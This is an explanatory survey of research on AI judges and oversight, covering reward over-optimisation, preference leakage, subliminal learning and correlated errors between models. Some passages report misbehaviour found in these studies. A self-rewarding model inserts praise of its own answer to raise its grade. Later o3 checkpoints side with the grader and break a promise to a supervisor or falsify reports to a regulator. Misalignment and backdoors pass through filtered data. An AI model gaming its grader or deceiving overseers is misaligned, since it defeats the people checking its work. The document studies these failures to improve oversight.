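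The same curve appears in methods that train a target directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to results from these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't stop the over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. In their model, true quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The gain is then at most about:

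σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. If every comparison is relevant, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 10%, so adding comparisons from the same source is a slow way to make a judge safer to optimise against. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and much smaller Qwen models as judges, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

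### What an unused judge can show

The judge that supplied the reward is a poor choice for measuring the result. Training favors answers that the judge scores highly, including answers that exploit its mistakes, and the judge will make the same mistakes in the final test. *MatrixReward* used one Qwen judge for both the reward and the final test.

A judge not used in training can partly separate improvement from exploitation. Suppose the training judge's average score rises by three points and the unused judge's score, on the same scale, rises by one. At least two of the three points come from features that the unused judge doesn't reward. If the unused judge's score starts to fall while the training judge's score keeps rising, the target was probably better earlier in training.

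The remaining point may not reflect better quality either, because both scores rise if both judges reward markdown or accept the same false claim. Gao and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment, because the large reward model and the small ones all had the GPT-3 design. They warned that reward models may be substantially correlated, so their results might not carry over to real use. They also noted that a gap between the labels and what people want would cause further over-optimisation, which their experiment couldn't measure.

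A judge kept out of training also loses its value as developers use it to choose between models. A developer who tests 50 versions of a model with the judge and keeps the highest scorer has run best-of-n selection against it. This favours versions that the judge overrates, though much more weakly than thousands of training steps against it would.

### A model that chose its own reward

When a model judges its own answers without a written criterion, little ties its scores to anything outside the training loop. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, this way. The 2,400 training prompts were mostly questions about the model itself, its welfare and AI risk, along with moral dilemmas. In each of 600 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts. Zhong then asked it to give each answer a reward from 0 to 9 and trained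 it on those rewards.

In 30 runs, the model received a plain request to grade the answer. In another 30, it was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating reply earned a reward only for containing a valid number, so nothing directly rewarded the model for grading generously.

All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed feelings in a human-like way, and others professed love for the universe, loyalty to a political party or a state of bliss. One wrote strings of hyphenated words. The starting model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Within a run, answers to different questions were largely consistent.

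One model learned to include praise for its own answer, writing "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." The grader read that text before scoring the answer, so the praise could raise the reward even if the rest of the answer stayed the same.

Chance probably decided much of the direction of the drift. Before training, 42 of the model's 71 single-number replies to the plain request were 9. Many of the 16 answers in a group would therefore have had the same score, and a few stray ratings could determine what the model learned. Because the model graded its own answers, each update also changed the grader for the next batch. Retraining on an even mixture of true and false expressions had also gone in different directions in different runs, but here the model's own ratings drove the drift.

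Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. Many trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflates the number that seemed to claim consciousness or suffering. Developers also don't usually train with a 2-billion-parameter judge that is given no criterion. The experiment shows that a self-rewarding loop can change a model a lot without a stable goal, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen in larger systems.

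### Learning what the grader rewards

A target can exploit a judge without any concept of being graded, because training strengthened the answers that scored well. It could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the same answer would satisfy both the grader and the users.

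Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made them want different things. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the two preferences changed places. In other pairs, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the place of the users. The measure was:

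grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might treat a prompt statement as a test. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and in most tests the gaps matched the party each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

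They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while preferences between those other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

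A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none explained the change.

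The grader in these documents was an automated code grader, so the study doesn't show that models learn the preferences of an AI judge. A target might find a close relative's verdicts especially easy to predict, but the study didn't test this. The results are still relevant to testing a target with a judge that wasn't used in training. Such a judge can expose answers that exploit the training judge's particular mistakes, but a target that can work out what each new grader rewards may satisfy the new one too. In the terms of Bayes' rule, p_M then approaches p_A, and passing is weak evidence of how the model behaves when nothing is grading it.

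The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

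Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reward-seeking, and suggests that more varied training makes it more likely. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them earns a reward in about 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. Developers usually add varied tasks to stop a model from relying on a narrow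 shortcut. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards also earns a high reward on the new tasks.

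## What students inherit from teachers, and how related judges score them

A model can also pick up another model's habits without any reward, by training on text the other model wrote. Developers call this *distillation* and often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In the tenant example, a judge related to the assistant may overrate the student trained on the assistant's answers, because the student now writes like the assistant. The student may also have picked up traits that don't appear in those answers.

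### Preference leakage

*Preference leakage* is the inflation of a student's scores because its judge is related to its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, define it by comparing two judges that are equally good at assessing answers. One is related to the teacher and the other isn't. Leakage occurs if:

average score from the related judge > average score from the unrelated judge

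The teacher and the judge can be the same model or separate models from the same family. One can also descend from the other, either through further training or by learning from the other's output.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They used versions of both students that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that the students wouldn't already have another chatbot's habits. The judges then compared the students' answers in pairs, on 500 questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

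For each student, the researchers took the win rate from its teacher and the win rate from the rival's teacher:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of the two rates) ÷ average of the two rates

The leakage score is the average excess of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% of the time when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so the excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Gemini's student has the same excess, so the leakage score is 20%.

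| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges had a student in each contest, so the score combines the favouritism of both. With evenly matched students, 23.6% could mean that each judge departed from a fair result by about 12 points, or that only one did, by about twice as much. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those two are fair. If they prefer similar writing, each would rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the score would be about zero even if both overrated that kind of writing.

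A test with human labels avoids this problem. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. One answer in each pair came from a student model, such as Vicuna, that had learned from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 sometimes picked the worse answer, and its error rate was 17.8 points higher when the mistake favoured the student than when it favoured the other model.

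### How the relationship affects the score

The next comparison used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
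| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model first learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training text for a new Mistral student. The judge's preference for the new student was almost as strong as its preference for a student it had taught directly. A developer could therefore use a teacher whose name differs from the judge's and still get most of the inflation.

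The older judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They are weaker judges, and a judge that picked at random would have a leakage score of zero, so distance within the family may not be the only reason for their low score. GPT-4o and Gemini had the strongest leakage of the three Mistral pairs, so other pairs may have lower scores throughout.

The score also depends on how the student learns. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students trained first on human-written answers and then on the teachers' choices between pairs of answers. It was −2.7% when the students saw four examples of the teachers' text in their prompts but didn't train on it. When Li and colleagues mixed a teacher's text with other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, and no share was clearly safe. The smallest students in three model lines had the highest scores, perhaps because a small model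 mostly learns features that recur in every example, such as the format.

### Why leakage is harder to detect than self-preference

A developer can suspect self-preference when the judge and the target have the same name, but to suspect leakage they need to know which model taught the target, and most companies don't publish their training data.

Judges can't reliably identify their own students. When Li and colleagues asked whether a text came from a related student, GPT-4o was right 41% of the time on single answers and 52% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini did about as badly. Yet BERT, a much older and smaller language model, learned to tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance. The students' writing therefore carried clear traces of their teachers, and the judges favoured those traces without being able to identify their source. This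 makes self-recognition, one of the suspected causes of self-preference, unlikely to explain much of the leakage.

Writing style and format explain part of the leakage. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise one of these features at a time. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the original format. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% in each case. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

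Leakage may affect public rankings. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which a version of GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. But four models are too few to separate leakage from other differences between the two rankings.

Two simple remedies didn't reduce the judge's bias in the test with human labels. The bias was 17.8 points originally, 18.3 after changing the judge's instructions, and 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers. Adjusting the verdicts with a correction estimated on separate examples reduced it to 7.3.

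### Traits that pass through numbers

Style and layout are visible in the training text, but a teacher can also pass a trait to a student through data that does not mention the trait. This is called *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in April 2026.

Researchers told GPT-4.1, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A typical prompt in such experiments gives a few three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more, with no other text. The researchers discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained another copy of the model, the "student", on the rest, without the instruction about owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time,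 compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

They also proved a result that helps explain this. If the student starts from the same weights (parameters) as the teacher, then under suitable conditions a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) restate this result in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

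The algebra is short for a student that minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change t. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × t. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by:

s = η × Jᵀ × J × t

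The dot product of s and t is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction:

s · t = η × |J × t|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless t has no effect on this output. This holds for any input, such as a list of numbers or a maths problem. But if the student had started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the product could be negative.

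This result concerns weights, and moving the student's weights slightly towards the teacher's needn't noticeably change its behaviour. The result also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose weights are unchanged and whose preference for owls comes from a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats adds a roughly constant shift, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads.

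When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's number sequences transmitted almost none of the preference. Sequences from a model with the vector added but no instruction did transmit it. The student developed a similar vector during training, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the new preference. For some animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector didn't change the model's stated favourite, and preferences for those animals didn't transfer through numbers either.

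*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives further evidence that the signal comes from accidental connections in the weights, not from any meaning in the numbers. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer stronger, presumably because the noise created more arbitrary links between animals and numbers that both models shared.

### Misaligned teachers and filtered text

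Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether a student can inherit misalignment, rather than a harmless love of owls, from more realistic training data than random numbers. They trained a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, on bad answers about medicine or sport until it gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts. The teacher then answered harmless prompts on many subjects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed misaligned or incoherent answers. The researchers trained a student, starting from the original Llama, on the remaining answers. It gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of the test prompts, up from 6.7% before training.

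The researchers also tried two other ways of learning from the teacher. In one, the student matched the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word-piece. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher reported only how probable it found each word-piece the student had chosen. These are the shares of misaligned answers after training on general prompts or on maths problems:

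| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the last row, the teacher only scored text and wrote none, so the result is relevant to judges that supply rewards. In a further test, Gemini removed the student's misaligned texts before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the student's texts but didn't reduce the final misalignment. The student's misalignment rate still rose to 21.8% when the text was the reference solutions to the maths problems and the misaligned teacher supplied its full probabilities for them.

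Gemini filtered the training texts and later judged the student trained on them. It passed the texts as harmless but then found misalignment in the student, so its filtering failed even though it could recognise misaligned answers. The researchers checked its grading against human labels and a second AI judge.

These teachers were extreme, since a developer would notice a model that misbehaves in five answers out of six. Good behaviour also transferred in the same way. When the researchers gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students back close to the original model's level.

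### The dispute over LoRA

Many experiments on subliminal learning used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of training an existing model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA addition has 64,000.

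Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, where Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its prompt began with the default instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit behaviour reliably.

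*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased.

Full fine-tuning needed more data than rank-1 training to transmit the teacher's preference. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a rank-1 student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every rank tested transmitted the preference strongly. At higher ranks, repeating a smaller set of sequences did not make up for having fewer of them, and 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two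 passes over 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small dataset, whereas a restricted one has to find a simple change that makes all the sequences more likely, such as a love of cats. Penalties that kept students close to the original model, a common safeguard, also strengthened transfer. The researchers reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer among those that left the student coherent, so the percentages show how strong transfer can be, not how strong it usually is.

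Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, with a simpler optimiser than the one Blank and colleagues had thought necessary. Together with the results of Feng and colleagues, this shows that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. The finding about prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default instructions they used in training.

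It is less clear how readily important traits transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that a prompted teacher transmitted a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to transmit a more complex bias such as "AI is superior to humans". But Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transmitted better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent. They describe this as proof that such transfer is possible, but warn that it is sensitive to the exact set-up.

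### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are enough to move a student towards its teacher, but not that they are necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether they are, using small models whose training histories are public, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Students trained on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal, while control students trained on sequences from the unmodified models. The researchers measured the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, which would rarely exceed 6% by chance.

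| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
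| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without shared weights, but it is much weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

When the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its full probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher based on the student's own model. This transfer is easier to explain because the teacher's probabilities include the one for the word "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a similar calculation, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one, though some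 still passed between copies of the same model.

Some of the hidden signals in numbers are also simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher started a reply with it. These random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the preference transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So in some small models, the teacher's preference mostly shows up as a change in which numbers it uses most often.

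### Transfer to related traits

A student may not inherit exactly the trait its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals or cities, with 30 options in each category, and measured how much more likely the student became to choose each option. Teacher and student always started from the same model. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

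In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own option still came first in about 25% of cases, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance among 30 options. The gains also clustered among similar options, so an audit that tests a student only for its teacher's known fault could miss a related fault that has grown more.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Askin and colleagues found that it carried over more strongly to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a new kind of task on the same subject. If a teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring, checking the student only on medical summaries would be a poor test of whether it had inherited the misalignment.

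### What a filter can find

In the number experiments, a judge filtering the teacher's text would have found nothing objectionable left to remove. The teacher also doesn't need to choose the subject of the text to influence the student. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, studied subliminal learning from faithful paraphrases, in which a teacher with a favourite animal reworded sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes.

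Ordinary prose can contain more evidence of a teacher's preference than numbers do. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A judge that knows the target removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference, but students trained on the rest still acquire it, even if they come from other model families. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces in the remaining answers that people and AI judges can often identify. Those traces probably explain why the preference can pass between unrelated models, which don't share the accidental connections that transfer through numbers seems to rely on.

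A trait can also pass through text that the teacher only selected. *Logit-linear selection* starts with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model scores each pair with and without an instruction such as "You really love owls":

score = log(preferred ÷ rejected, with the instruction) − log(preferred ÷ rejected, without it)

Here "preferred" and "rejected" are the probabilities the model gives the two answers. If the preferred answer is normally twice as probable as the rejected one, and six times as probable with the instruction, the score is log 3. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to select subsets of a public dataset that made students flatter users or behave in misaligned ways, and the effects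 carried over to different student models. The result shows that a selector's leanings can reach a student even if every selected text looks normal, although an ordinary judge doesn't select data by this formula.

Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method for detecting the hidden trait. It looks for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the dataset. SALVE first uses a block of numbers in place of a written instruction and adjusts it until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model put that block into words, building the wording sentence by sentence and keeping the sentences that best help the model predict the data.

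SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. GPT-5.4-mini named it in none, even though it saw examples from the data and proposed instructions over many rounds. The data contained the signal, but finding it required a model's exact probabilities. SALVE's theory assumes that the teacher's trait came from an instruction and that nobody filtered its replies, so a trait acquired through training may be harder to recover.

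Inspecting the data also can't show how much a student will inherit, because the same sequences can have little effect under one training method and a large effect under another. SALVE recovered traits from some datasets that had not changed the student under standard training. Hu and colleagues then changed which parts of the student they trained, and the student began to show the traits.

Testing the finished student can also miss a preference it has inherited. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), Feng followed a student through training on sequences from a cat-loving teacher. For about a thousand steps, the student almost never named cats when asked for its favourite animal, while the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose steadily. A judge that read only the student's answers during that time would have had no sign of the change.

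## How often similar models make the same mistake

A developer who distrusts a judge because it is related to the target can have a model from another company check the same answers. The second model's approval adds little if both models tend to be wrong about the same things.

### False agreement

*Error correlation* measures how much more often two models err on the same items than independent models with the same error rates would. *False agreement* occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect the two with a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r the correlation between their errors:

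false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The product p₁ × p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing |
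|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims. With these error rates, false agreement reaches that limit at a correlation of 0.69. Even at a correlation of 0.3, false agreement is five times as common as it would be if the models' errors were independent, and the second model exposes only about half of the better model's errors.

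Suppose half of all claims are false and the two models both accept 90% of the true ones. If their errors are independent, 0.6% of the claims they both accept are false. This rises to 2.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. Suppose the developer replaced the model that has a 10% error rate with one that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the better model's. False agreement would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%.

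### Fifteen models on the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models assessed claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, inferences from short texts and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations to tell true claims from false ones. A model's activations might contain information that is missing from its answer, so two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons.

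In their answers, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false claims on average, largely because they said "Yes" too readily. This false agreement fell to 13.3% when the cut-off was adjusted so that the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. With the probes, it was 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, which reduced the part of false agreement due to chance overlap from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation hardly changed, falling from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement between the models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

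Choosing the second model from another family lowered error correlation but had little effect on false agreement. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, while false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise seems to come from two less accurate models that appeared only in cross-family pairs because the study included no other models from their families. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% both within and across families.

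The benefit is small because, in the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing correlation by a quarter removes about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by testing a particular pair of models than by checking which companies made them.

These models judged fixed claims without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues didn't test how one model judges text that the other wrote, and they note that errors may be more correlated in that case.

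### A minimum from contradictory claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires gold labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without them. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and showed the model each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The developer can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

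Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Those 6 contradictions prove that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Its verdicts are consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabelled verdicts can't give a higher minimum, because the verdicts would be the same if the true and false claims in such a pair changed places.

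On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, after the adjustment for saying "Yes" too readily. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. This method works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all their shared errors are consistent. A low minimum therefore doesn't show that a model trained to be consistent shares few errors with another.

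### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert a developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often the wrong answers matched, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

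When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. According to the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched more often than two average models, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

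Shared wrong answers inflate the scores of models weaker than the judge. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the target answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 15, the judge marks 9 wrong answers as correct. It also rejects the target's 5 correct answers on questions the judge gets wrong, so the target scores 64. If the wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the judge would accept 5 wrong answers and reject 5 correct ones, giving the correct score of 60. Kim and colleagues found such inflation for every judge they plotted on HELM, and it was often larger for models related to the judge. Models more accurate than the judge received scores that were too low.

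A comparison with random choices can exaggerate how dependent two models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one option, 20% another and 10% a third, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 54% of the time. The test for hidden dependence that Kuai and colleagues developed in 2026 allows for this. For each pair of models, the other models in the study show how hard every question is and how tempting each wrong option is. The test then measures two things:

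excess joint failure = average of [easiness × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0, − pᵢ × pⱼ)]

excess matching = average of [surprise × (1 if wrong answers match, otherwise 0, − chance of a match)]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' failure rates on questions of that difficulty. The easiness weight makes joint failures on easy questions count for more, and the weights can be stronger or weaker than in this version. The surprise weight, which is the negative logarithm of the chance of a match, makes unlikely matches count for more. Only questions that both models fail add to the second measure. Kuai and colleagues simulated independent models to see how large either result could be by luck.

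A study of 18 models from six families found significant dependence among them. Judges that were more dependent on a target also tended to over-endorse its answers, with a correlation of about 0.51 on a knowledge benchmark and 0.45 on a mathematics benchmark. Giving less weight to judges that depended on the target or on one another raised accuracy 3.5 points above a simple majority vote.

### Similar judges and similar teachers

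Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models with a single number, which they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is about 0.42. A similarity of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would. The measure also uses the probability each model gives every option, so a confident answer counts differently from a near tie.

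Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models are more similar to good judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

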